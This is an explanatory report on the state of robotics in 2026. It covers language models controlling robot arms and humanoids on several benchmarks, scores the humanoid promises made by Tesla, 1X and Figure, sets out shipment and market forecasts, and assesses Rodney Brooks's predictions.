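In the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models overtook specialised robot models in several tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and how the painting was astonishingly good after five iterations.

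These models often control a robot by writing code. They examine the camera image, calculate where an object is, write a few lines that move the arm, and check what happened. In effect, this automates the old method of programming robots by hand. Because the model can write a new program for each cup, it needs no demonstrations of the task.

In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) compared several ways to control a real two-armed robot for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations. When GPT-6 Astra used camera images to direct the arms, it succeeded in 90% of trials on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When the model could only choose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded in 25% of trials on the easier test. Each attempt with the camera-based method cost about $5.

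Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also found that results depend on how the model is connected to the robot. Language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but they completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. A humanoid has to coordinate dozens of joints many times a second, which suits a fast, specialised network better than a slow one that reasons in words. Google DeepMind divides the work in much the same way, pairing a planning model with Gemini Robotics 2.5.

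XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has produced the clearest measurement of recent progress on real robots. Its Ember-0 test gives a two-armed robot 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. XDOF runs the test on six identical workstations, and people record every missed grasp and collision. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later. With 480 attempts per model, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier valid attempts. XDOF expects models to score near the maximum before long.

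GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 out of 100 on an easier set of tasks with physical robot arms, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The firm, which tests AI models independently, is now adding harder tasks.

### Pianos and dishwashers

Artificial Analysis has also tested whether language models can operate an entire humanoid, though only in simulation. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks for a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at a task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and objects.

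GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 43. Success varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 40 of its 61 successes on four tasks that it completed every time: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart from a conveyor, and walking the robot to its destination. The other models also completed the walking task every time.

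In 90 attempts between them, the models put a dish from a table into a dishwasher rack only five times, and none of them moved any laundry from a chair into a washing machine. A forecaster who judged by human effort would have expected housework to be easier than playing an unfamiliar tune, since more people can put a sock in a washing machine. But a robot has to grip a dish or a sock securely, while a piano or an abacus stays in place and needs only a precise push. The simulation of cloth and contact is also imperfect, so laundry may be harder or easier in the test than it would be for a real G1.

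Speed and cost are further problems. The MIT page *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models pause for a long time between commands, because they think slowly and internet connections add delay. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in RoboDojo-RC, a test on real robots, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each success took about 30 minutes and $115 in computing, nearly all of it spent on failed attempts. At one success in ten, that works out to about three minutes and $12 per attempt, which would be tolerable if most attempts succeeded.

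Playground, which sells robot evaluations, combines many tests into one index that measures the odds that one model outscores another on the same test. Language models now hold first and second place, ahead of every dedicated robot model. For two years the leader's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. Playground calculates that if the faster pace lasts another year, the best model will complete nine in ten of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks. At the slower pace it would complete about a quarter.

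The faster projection extrapolates a year ahead from less than three months of data, and most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart. Dedicated robot models have stayed on the slower trend. But the improvement is broad. The best models now succeed at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks that Playground has tracked since January 2025, up from 25% of them three months earlier. Playground believes that AI companies have begun training their language models specifically to operate robots, because the two leading models do this better than their coding skill would predict. If so, some of the jump may be a one-time gain from training a neglected skill.

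### Twenty-seven tasks with no progress

In all these tests, the robot is told fairly directly what to do. *Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested whether AI systems can work out for themselves how to reach a physical goal. Its benchmark, WorldLeague, has 60 tasks for simulated robots in furnished rooms. In one, the robot must turn a cutting board to fit it into a narrow storage slot. In another, it must clear a kitchen work area, deliver an apple, and then check whether the area is blocked again.

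Zhou and colleagues ran 13 systems. Eight were language models that can interpret images. They chose movements, such as raising the arm by eight centimetres, which a controller carried out. Three were vision-language-action models, and two were world-action models, which predict the coming camera images along with the robot's movements. All 13 attempted the same 59 tasks, once each:

| Best result by any of the 13 systems | Tasks |
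|---|---|
| Goal achieved | 16 |
| Some progress, but no success | 16 |
| No progress at all | 27 |

Claude Fable 5.2 achieved 12 of the 59 goals, more than any other system. Its overall total of 13 out of 60 includes a task whose goal was already met when the simulation began. The two best vision-language-action models, π0.5 and one other, each achieved three goals, two of which mainly required looking at the right things.

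Understanding the scene helped the language models surprisingly little. They also had to answer questions about each scene and what had happened in it. In the 347 attempts where they answered every question correctly, they still made no progress towards the physical goal in 249 (72%), compared with 76% of all attempts. The models also misjudged when they had finished. They declared a task complete 279 times but had achieved the goal in only 41 of those cases.

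A single attempt is a noisy measure. When Zhou and colleagues ran one model on all 60 tasks again, its score changed on 11 of them, though its average hardly moved. The benchmark also favours puzzles over routine chores, and the systems used different robots and controls. A specialised model that had practised in these rooms would probably have done better. But people do not spend weeks training a helper in their own kitchen before asking it to fetch something, so the results are relevant to a general-purpose robot. GPT-6.2 Astra was not among the 13, and it might have cleared some of the 27, given its results elsewhere.

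### A 100,000-year data gap

One popular explanation for these limits is a shortage of training data. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots were about 100,000 years of data behind language models. The estimate is based on how long a person would take to read a language model's training text. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) contains about 11 trillion words, which would take someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, about 90,000 years. π0 had learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over a year.

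The estimate gives only a sense of scale, because an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of folding shirts. Robot data has also grown quickly. The American start-up Generalist reported 270,000 hours of manipulation data in November 2025, while a 20-year-old has been awake for fewer than 120,000 hours. The quantity of data can't be the only problem, since Generalist's robots are still less dexterous than most adults. People also have a sense of touch and abilities inherited through evolution, so the kind of data and the method of learning must matter as well.

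WorldLeague's results are a small piece of evidence on the same point. A model that Xiaomi had trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements achieved none of the 59 goals, while π0.5, trained on far less robot data, achieved three.

Companies are trying four ways to get more data:

- *Fleets of robots.* Teleoperation gives exactly the right kind of record, but an hour of data costs at least an hour of someone's time. To collect 100,000 years of it, 10,000 operators working 2,000 hours a year would need 44 years. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion. Robots that already do paid work can collect data as a by-product. Goldberg favours this route and wants engineers to use conventional methods to make robots useful enough to sell in the first place. He co-founded a company that makes parcel-sorting robots, so he has an interest in it too.
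- *Simulation.* Gao and colleagues point out that real attempts use up time, equipment and often a person's effort to reset the scene. Simulated practice avoids these costs and has worked very well for walking. It works less well for hands, because small errors in simulated friction or softness decide whether a grip holds.
- *Human video.* Films of people doing chores are cheap and show far more homes than any robot fleet will visit. They do not record what commands a robot would need, so a program has to estimate the hand's movements and translate them to a different body.
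- *Generated worlds.* AI can now build the practice environment. For Gemini Robotics 2.5, a general Google model called Gemini 4 Argon turned images of real scenes into simulated copies and generated thousands of practice runs in them. It also watched videos of failures, suggested causes and tested remedies.

Generated worlds could make the biggest difference to how robots get training data, because computers would supply both the scenes and the practice. 智东西 reports that combining simulated runs with real demonstrations helps robots adapt faster to new scenes and objects. Google DeepMind has not shown how much of the improvement came from the simulated runs. Like other simulations, a generated kitchen also models friction poorly.

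### Can a robot learn dexterity by watching?

Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. In 2025 he criticised Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure for planning to teach robots dexterity from videos of people at work. He says the great successes of machine learning relied on data that engineers had already learned to capture and prepare. Speech recognition built on decades of work by telephone engineers on which features of sound matter to a listener. Image networks were designed to treat a cat as a cat wherever it appears in the picture. Language models start from text that software has cut into useful fragments. Nobody has a comparable way to record and prepare touch. Video leaves out touch and force, which human hands depend on, so Brooks thinks even an unlimited supply of it will not produce dexterous robots.

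The most direct evidence against him comes from the roboticist Benjie Holson, who in 2025 proposed a "humanoid Olympics" of everyday tasks that were supposed to be beyond existing robots. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had done several of them. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits he expected that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company's robots have no force sensors and learned both tasks from camera images and hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations.

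That result refutes the broad claim that delicate contact is impossible without touch, but it is less directly relevant to Brooks's complaint about human video. In a teleoperated demonstration, the operator controls the same robot that will later do the task. The recorded commands contain some information about force, because a gripper commanded to close further than it can must be pressing on something. A video of a person spreading peanut butter doesn't contain that information.

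In late 2025, researchers at Physical Intelligence and their collaborators also tested human video as training data. They found that once a model had learned from enough varied robot data, adding videos of people could nearly double its performance in situations that only the videos had shown. The tasks included sorting eggs and tidying a dresser. The robot could already grip objects, so it mostly had to learn from the videos where each one went. Human video is therefore useful data, but this experiment gives little reason to think that a robot can learn from it how hard to squeeze.

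Other results fit Brooks's argument better. Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 74% to 90% of attempts with simple two-fingered grippers across three groups of tasks, but in only 32% to 44% of attempts on four of the five tasks listed for its five-fingered hand. The tasks were different, so the hand may have had harder ones. 量子位 observes that robot models do well at plain grasping and placing, and much worse with complicated contact, tools and soft objects. People rely most on touch in these cases.

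Brooks's example of the woman who lit a match with numbed fingertips may explain why both sides can find support. Like her, robots that rely on vision can do more than Brooks's argument suggests, but they do much of it slowly and unreliably. A fair test would train the same hand on the same tasks with and without touch data, then compare both speed and success rate.

Another of Brooks's claims has held up less well. Samuel Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* quotes him as saying that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The models that now lead Playground's index began as language models. Anyone who relied on Brooks's claim in 2025 would have badly misjudged developments in 2026, although it can be defended by reading "language" narrowly, since the models have also learned from images and code.

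### Which of the old failures remain?

The earlier disappointments give a more practical measure of progress than any index:

| Old failure | What robots can do in 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| HERO 1 counted syllables and fetched the wrong drink | Follow ordinary instructions, including some of several steps | Reliable judgement of when the job is done |
| Engineers had to program every task by hand | Learn a task from demonstrations, or write their own code for it | High success rates on a new task without extra training |
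| Berkeley's robot took 25 minutes to fold a towel | Fold varied clothes for hours with a well-practised model | Equal skill with trousers, shirts and tangled piles in a general model |
| Tesla's robot could not place fluffy mats | Tie a knot, spread a T-shirt, hang a cardigan | The consistency that a production line needs |
| McCarthy's robot lacked common sense | Answer most questions about a scene correctly | Acting on the answers |
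| Gemini could not wash dishes or clothes | Put dishes in a sink and laundry in a basket | The whole chore, from dirty table to full cupboard |
| No robot could help a guest out of a coat | Avoid people more reliably while working near them | Safe physical help for a person |

The second row matters most for whether a robot counts as general-purpose. The bracket-sorting robot at Mercedes-Benz had a general model, but Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that its performance rose markedly after a few weeks of further training for the job. That is much less time than it takes to design and build a welding line, and it is easily worthwhile for a factory that will sort brackets for years. A household cannot have specialists spend a few weeks training the robot for each new chore, so it needs one that does well on the first day with the plates and cupboards already there.

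## How do the humanoid promises made since 2020 stand?

Since 2021 several companies have promised humanoids that would work in factories or do housework, usually within one to three years. Enough of those deadlines have passed to score the promises. The table counts a promise as kept only if the promised event happened by the date given.

| When made | Promise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
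| August 2021 | Tesla will show a working prototype in 2022 | Kept |
| April 2022 | Tesla hopes its robot will be ready for production in 2023 | Missed by about three years |
| April 2024 | Tesla's robots will work in its own factories by the end of 2024 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Tesla will begin deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | Tesla will build about 10,000 robots in 2025, with several thousand doing useful things | Missed by more than 90% |
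| February 2025 | Figure sees a way to ship 100,000 robots over four years | Open until early 2029 |
| October 2025 | 1X will deliver its home robot in the United States in 2026 | Reports conflict |
| By the end of 2025 | Humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030 | Open, but very unlikely |
| January 2026 | Tesla will unveil its third-generation robot by the end of March | Missed |
| January 2026 | Tesla will start production before the end of 2026 | Kept |
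| October 2026 | Tesla will deliver to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |
| November 2026 | Tesla's robot will wash dishes and put them away within 12 to 18 months | Open until May 2028 |

### Optimus, from costume to production line

Tesla announced its humanoid, Optimus, in 2021 at an event featuring a person in a skintight outfit. New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker* followed 11 of Elon Musk's promises about the robot and judged that he had clearly kept only one, the promise of a prototype. He kept a second when production started in 2026. Both promises were about showing or making the robot. His promises that Optimus would do useful work or be delivered to a customer have failed in every case where the deadline has passed.

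Tesla's date for delivering Optimus to outside customers has moved back almost as fast as time has passed. In April 2024 Musk expected deliveries to begin in 2025. Morris (2024) reported that by July he hoped for high production for other companies in 2026. In October 2026 he told investors to expect deliveries around the end of 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). If the first promise meant the end of 2025, the expected wait fell from 20 months to 14 over 30 months. At that rate the first delivery would come in 2032. That date illustrates the risk of further delay but is not a forecast, because two dates are weak evidence of a trend and Tesla now has a production line, which it lacked in 2024.

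The biggest miss was in 2025. That January, Musk said that Tesla's internal plan called for roughly 10,000 robots and that he was confident several thousand would be useful by December. Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) gives the target as 5,000 and cites a report that Tesla had built a few hundred after nearly eight months. Tesla had reportedly dropped the plan over the summer, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Optimus Plans Evaporated* (2025). A year after the promise, Musk said that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way". Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing 'useful work' at Tesla* (2026) quotes the remark and reports no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds.

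Tesla's written updates to investors have been more cautious than Musk's own statements, but not always accurate. In its January 2026 update, Tesla promised to unveil Optimus V3 by March and start production by the end of the year. It missed the March date but did start production that year. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted Musk's warning that early production would be "agonizingly slow". In April he postponed the unveiling and said that production would begin in late July or August. Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026) reports that he also called the year's output "literally impossible to predict", because the robot has 10,000 unique parts and the production line is entirely new.

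Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) both listed the Optimus lines in California and Texas as under construction. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Tesla announced on 21 October that its Fremont factory had begun making the first production-quality robots. Production therefore began between late July and 21 October, which meets the January promise and may or may not meet the April one. The third generation's unveiling is eight months late and still has no date, according to 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026).

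Tesla has not said how many robots the line makes, and the October update gave no figures for output, orders or revenue (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Unconfirmed reports put production at several hundred a week, about ten times the second-quarter rate, according to IT之家's *马斯克：预计未来12-18个月Optimus人形机器人能做家务劳动* (2026). The line's planned capacity is about 20,000 a week, which Musk thinks will take at least another year to reach.

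All the robots so far have stayed inside Tesla, either on its production lines or in its "Optimus Academy", where they practise tasks and collect training data. Tesla wants 10,000 to 20,000 robots for the academy. At 300 a week, building 10,000 would take about eight months. Tesla needs these robots to find out how to make Optimus useful, so rising production is not yet evidence that customers want to buy them.

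Musk now describes the obstacles in much the same terms as his critics. Lambert reports that the hand is the main hardware problem, that the custom gears may not be reliable, and that Tesla still has to make sure a robot doesn't wear out after a month. In Tesla's July earnings call (Tesla, 2026), Musk said that no humanoid, including Tesla's, could yet do generalised tasks and that the impressive demonstrations online were pre-programmed or remote-controlled. This was unfair to laboratories whose robots already worked from learned models.

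Musk's latest dates are just as ambitious. On 19 November he said that within 12 to 18 months Optimus would learn to take out the rubbish, wash dishes and put them in the cupboard. One successful demonstration of these chores would fulfil that promise, even if no household owned the robot. On 3 December he told shareholders to expect a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). A smaller promise has already started to slip. On 21 October Musk said that Tesla would show Optimus doing unscripted tasks within a month or two, but four weeks later he said that it might take another month or two.

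### NEO and its operators

The American-Norwegian company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for private homes. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and customers can reserve one for $200. Mielnik (2026) reports in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that in July 2026 1X still expected NEO to reach American homes around the end of the year, with human operators controlling it at first.

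It is unclear whether deliveries have begun. *Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) says that NEO ships to American homes, and the Russian magazine Computerra (2026) reported in October that humanoids had arrived in people's flats. But *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) described NEO that same month as available for pre-order. None of these sources says how many robots have been delivered. NEO is best scored as a product on sale, and 1X has a few weeks left to show that it met its promised date.

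None of these accounts gives the share of NEO's work that operators do, either. Computerra describes a robot controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO in October 2025, an operator controlled everything it did for her, and it took five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), citing an interview in Wired, reports that some of the movements in a video 1X released in July 2026 were also pre-programmed or remote-controlled. 钟 explains that 1X's strategy is to get a safe, soft robot into homes early, let people handle whatever the AI cannot, and use the resulting data to reduce the operators' share of the work.

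Quasar Industries also relied on a hidden operator in 1977, but 1X tells its customers about its operators, so they can decide whether to let a stranger see their kitchen through the robot's cameras.

Whether the strategy can make money depends on how much of the work operators do. A robot that works two hours a day runs for about 60 hours a month, so a $499 subscription brings in about $8 an hour. If an operator costs $20 an hour and controls one robot at a time, wages use up the subscription once operators handle 42% of the work. That leaves nothing to cover the robot, whose purchase price equals 40 monthly payments. 1X can afford this for a few thousand early customers whose homes supply training data, but probably not for millions.

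Other companies are copying the offer. Tuesday Labs, a New York start-up, takes $200 deposits for Voxel, a two-legged robot that would tidy rooms, water plants and remember where its owner left the keys. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports a projected price of $20,000 and a delivery date of "2028 or later", and says Voxel still needs a major hardware redesign. The delivery estimate is honest, but it sets no final deadline for the company to miss.

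### Figure and the 10% forecast

Figure, a Californian company founded in 2022, has the best-known record of factory work among the start-ups. Its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant while the plant made 30,000 cars, according to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026). The tracker describes the robots as "producing" the cars, which overstates their role. They loaded sheet-metal parts for welding, which is real work but done in a structured environment. One person working 40 hours a week would put in 1,250 hours in about seven months.

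In early 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said he saw a way to ship 100,000 robots over the next four years. The research firm Omdia estimated that the company shipped about 150 in 2025. Unless its output rose enormously in 2026, Figure would have to ship nearly all of the 100,000 in 2027 and 2028.

The boldest forecast of the period is that 10% of American households will have humanoids by 2030. It comes from the head of a humanoid company, whom Brooks quotes without naming. The United States has more than 130 million households, so this would require at least 13 million robots. The world's factories have accumulated 5 million industrial robots since 1961. If Tesla's Fremont line ran at its full planned rate and every robot went to an American home, it would need 13 years to make 13 million.

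Brooks overstates the case when he says that no technology has ever come close to spreading so fast. Amazon began selling its Echo speaker in late 2014, and by early 2018 roughly one in six American adults owned a smart speaker. But the cheapest of those speakers cost about $50, had no moving parts to wear out, and came from factories that already made similar products. A $20,000 robot that has not yet been shown to work in even one ordinary home is very unlikely to spread as quickly.

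### Who bought the humanoids of 2025?

Humanoids are selling, mostly in China and mostly to buyers who do not expect them to do a job. Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025:

| Maker | Country | Humanoids shipped in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | China | 5,168 |
| Unitree | China | 4,200 |
| UBTech | China | 1,000 |
| Figure | United States | About 150 |
| Agility | United States | About 150 |
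| Tesla | United States | About 150 |

Unitree says it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids, and the market-research firm IDC put the world total at about 18,000. Such counts are uncertain because analysts disagree about whether to include wheeled machines and robots that a maker keeps for itself. Tesla must have kept its 150, since it had no outside customers.

Full-year counts for 2026 will not appear until early 2027. At the end of 2025, the research firm TrendForce expected 2026 shipments to pass 50,000. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, spoke of 10,000 to 20,000 for his company alone, and UBTech planned capacity for 5,000. These are forecasts and plans, but the Chinese makers have been much better than Tesla at building roughly as many robots as they announce.

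The buyers fall into four groups. Universities and laboratories are the largest for Unitree, whose share prospectus attributed more than 70% of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to research and education. Entertainment comes next, with robots that dance at galas or that event organisers hire by the day for shop openings and weddings. The third group is data-collection centres, where people steer robots through chores to produce training examples. UBTech won several of its largest orders from these centres. The last group is companies that want the robot to do a job.

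Industry accounted for about 9% of Unitree's humanoid revenue. If the same share applied to every maker, between 1,200 and 1,600 of the humanoids shipped in 2025 would have gone to industrial customers. This estimate is rough because a share of revenue may differ from a share of units, and UBTech sells more to factories than Unitree does. It is also an upper limit on the number of productive robots, since Tesla's experience shows that a humanoid can be in a factory without doing useful work. Counting them all as productive would be similar to the mistake the forecasters of 1983 made when they counted the robots car makers planned to use as if they already worked.

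*Media Monitor* lists Unitree's full-size H2 at $29,900, which a laboratory can easily afford, so laboratories are likely buyers. The H2's battery lasts about three hours. Unitree claims eight hours for a newer version, the H2-X, but according to the caption on its promotional video, this is standing time. The video shows the robot lifting a car off a trapped person, and viewers cannot tell whether someone was controlling the robot.

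### A million robots in 2030?

Banks have published forecasts for 2030 and 2035 that differ by a factor of four to seven:

| Bank and date of forecast | Shipments in 2030 | Shipments in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, early 2024 | More than 250,000 | 1.4 million |
| Bank of America, 2025 | 1 million | 10 million |

Humanoid sales would have to grow by about 70% a year from IDC's count of 18,000 in 2025 to meet Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2030, and by about 123% a year to meet Bank of America's. American factories added robots at 24% a year in the 1980s, when forecasters expected 30% to 40%. Humanoid sales can grow faster than that for a while because they start from a small base, and by IDC's count they rose about sixfold in 2025. But the buyers behind that increase were mostly laboratories and entertainers. There are too few of them to buy a million robots a year, so both forecasts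 eventually depend on humanoids that work well enough for other customers.

Forecasters have mostly revised their estimates upward. In 2022 Goldman Sachs expected a humanoid market of $6 billion by 2035. In 2024 it raised this to $38 billion, citing faster progress in AI and a 40% fall in the cost of making a humanoid. In early 2026 Morgan Stanley doubled its forecast for Chinese sales that year, from 14,000 to 28,000. It had earlier predicted a billion humanoids by 2050, but expected adoption to stay fairly slow until the mid-2030s, so most of that forecast can't be tested soon.

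Banks also earn fees when robot companies sell shares, and Unitree went public in August 2026. An analyst who expected humanoids to fail would bring in little business, though this incentive doesn't make the banks' analysts dishonest.

Musk's financial interest is larger and easier to see. 中财网 reports that he expects Optimus to provide about 80% of Tesla's revenue in the long run, and one goal of his 2025 pay award is to deliver a million robots. According to 易, Tesla's operating profit fell by 56% in the third quarter of 2026 and its research spending rose by 69%. Tesla therefore needs its investors to believe in a very large robot market.

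Some company leaders have become more cautious. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from a humanoid conference in December 2025 at which one founder after another played down the excitement. Pras Velagapudi, the chief technology officer of Agility Robotics, said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids with Apple's Newton, a 1993 handheld computer that was the right idea before the technology was ready. The comparison leaves room for later success, since Apple released the iPhone 14 years after the Newton.

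Chris Walti, who led the Optimus team until 2022, called humanoids a ninth-inning problem in a field that had reached the third inning. By then he had founded a company that makes non-humanoid factory robots, so he also had a commercial interest. In the October call, Musk warned against expecting large sales in 2027, but he still calls Optimus the biggest product ever.

### Scoring Rodney Brooks

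The sceptics' predictions should be scored too. Brooks is the best sceptic to score because he has published dated predictions since January 2018 and reviews them every year. In an extra review in August 2026, he closed several of them early. The table judges his robot predictions more strictly, leaving each one open until its date.

| Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
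| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| Robot that gets around almost any American home: laboratory demonstration | No earlier than 2026 | Correct |
| The same: expensive product, then affordable product | No earlier than 2030, then 2035 | Open |
| Physical help for elderly people with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Open, probably correct |
| Parcel delivery from the van to inside the front door: laboratory demonstration | No earlier than 2025 | Correct |
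| The same: deployed systems | No earlier than 2028 | Open, probably correct |

None of these forecasts has failed, but a "no earlier than" forecast can be wrong only if the event happens early. Such a forecast deserves credit only if well-informed people expected the event sooner. Brooks deserves some credit because Musk expected thousands of useful humanoids in 2025.

Brooks can be wrong in both directions only where he also gives a latest date. Apart from the one for robot hands, the predictions of this kind that are far enough along to judge are about other subjects. He expected a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI between 2023 and 2027, and large language models became that in 2023, although he admits he had no idea what it would be. He expected an American rocket to carry people into orbit between 2019 and 2021, and SpaceX launched astronauts in 2020. He expected a second company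 to do the same by 2022, but Boeing did not until 2024. He expected space-tourism flights more than once a week at some time from 2022 to 2026, but that will not happen. He expected a major city to reserve a district for driverless cars by 2031, and now says that this prediction is in grave danger. The latest dates he missed, or looks likely to miss, were too optimistic. Brooks agrees that he has been a little too optimistic overall, though most of his readers in 2018 would not have expected that.

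He closed two predictions 18 months early because eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. On doorstep delivery, he points to a 2019 film by a car maker and a humanoid company in which a robot gets out of a van and carries a parcel up three steps. He thinks a real service of even that kind is hardly any closer. The sidewalk robots that deliver food need at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

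Slow progress in the past is weak evidence about the future when the technology has just sped up, and general-purpose AI models made their biggest gains at controlling robots in the months after his review. But deploying a service takes much longer than demonstrating it, so he will probably turn out to be right.

Brooks overstates his case in places. He says that the "homes" in humanoid videos are film sets with wide, clear walkways. Physical Intelligence has tested robots in real homes that were new to them, which contradicts his generalisation but not his prediction, since those robots were on wheels and did not have to climb stairs. In January 2026 he also wrote that humanoids could not get up after a fall and had batteries that lasted minutes. Unitree's smaller humanoid could already stand up unaided in 2025, and 钟 gives NEO's battery life as about four hours. Brooks has also argued that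 robots made lighter for safety are too weak to carry much. 1X claims that the 30-kilogram NEO can carry 25 kilograms. If so, he underestimated how much light robots can carry, though supporting an unsteady person on the way to the bathroom is harder than carrying a suitcase.

Brooks's most important robot forecast, which he made in 2025 in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, is that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He did not phrase it as a "no earlier than" date. Combined with his dates for dexterous hands, it implies that they will arrive between 2036 and 2040, unless he would count a hand as dexterous while still calling it pathetic. He has since added that dexterity may improve markedly in the next ten years and still be pathetic.

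Without a measurement, Brooks and his critics could look at the same robot in 2036 and both claim to have been right. The matchbox experiment, in which the woman took seven seconds before the anaesthetic, would provide a measurement. If by 2036 a customer can buy a robot that reliably does the same task in 14 seconds, without special training for matches, "pathetic" will be the wrong word.

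## Which effects of AI wait on robots, and which do not?

If dexterous robot hands arrive only in the late 2030s, AI will also be late to take on physical work such as bathing patients. The delay will not affect forecasts about work that AI can do without a body, such as proving theorems. Many forecasts fall in between because they concern work that is partly physical.

| Physical action needed | Examples | What limits the pace |
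|---|---|---|
| None | Mathematics, software, much of AI research | Computing power, and how quickly organisations use the results |
| Some | Laboratory science, building chip factories and power plants | The slowest physical step, which people can often do |
| Full | Housework, personal care, replacing all human labour | Robots that are capable, safe and cheap enough |

AI can make progress in mathematics without robots. Experts surveyed for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a $1 million prize. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems.

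AI research mostly belongs in the top row, because its experiments are computer programs. AI could therefore speed up this research without robots, using chips that already exist. But companies have also relied on a growing supply of chips and electricity, and people still have to build the factories and power plants.

Better robots would not shorten some physical delays. A drug trial has to run until doctors can see whether the patients are getting better, and a robot that could do everything a nurse does would not make a tumour shrink sooner.

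### Does "every task" include assembling a model car?

Some well-known forecasts of advanced AI include physical work and others don't, though they occasionally use the same abbreviation. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, uses HLMI to mean high-level machine intelligence, or unaided AI that outperforms human workers at "every task", including physical ones such as plumbing. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means human-level machine intelligence, which only has to outperform people at every cognitive task.

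On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) requires one system to pass tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and to assemble a detailed model car from the instructions when given suitable robot hardware. A companion question by Anthony (2020), about a "weakly general" system, does not require a robot.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) leaves out physical work. The AI it forecasts must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost.

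| Forecasters | Physical work required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Every physical task | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Assembling one model car | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | None | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project's respondents | None | 2030 |

Both the earliest and the latest of these dates are for definitions that require no physical work, so robots are not the main difference between the forecasts. The forecasts also came from different people and used standards that differ in other ways. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such an AI existed. Subtracting one survey's date from another's therefore does not show how many years robots add.

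Forecasts for even a single question can shift by years within months. According to the Longterm Wiki, the Metaculus median was April 2030 in February 2025, June 2033 that October, and September 2032 by March 2026. The question also sets a low bar for robots, because a single laboratory demonstration would satisfy it, and a machine that could assemble the required car might still be unable to clear a kitchen table.

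Definitions based on "all remote work" are hard to classify because some remote workers operate robots. An AI that could do every remote job could, for example, do the work of the people who steer 1X's home robot through a headset. Binder argues more broadly that remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control, so an AI that had mastered all of these could learn to run a machine.

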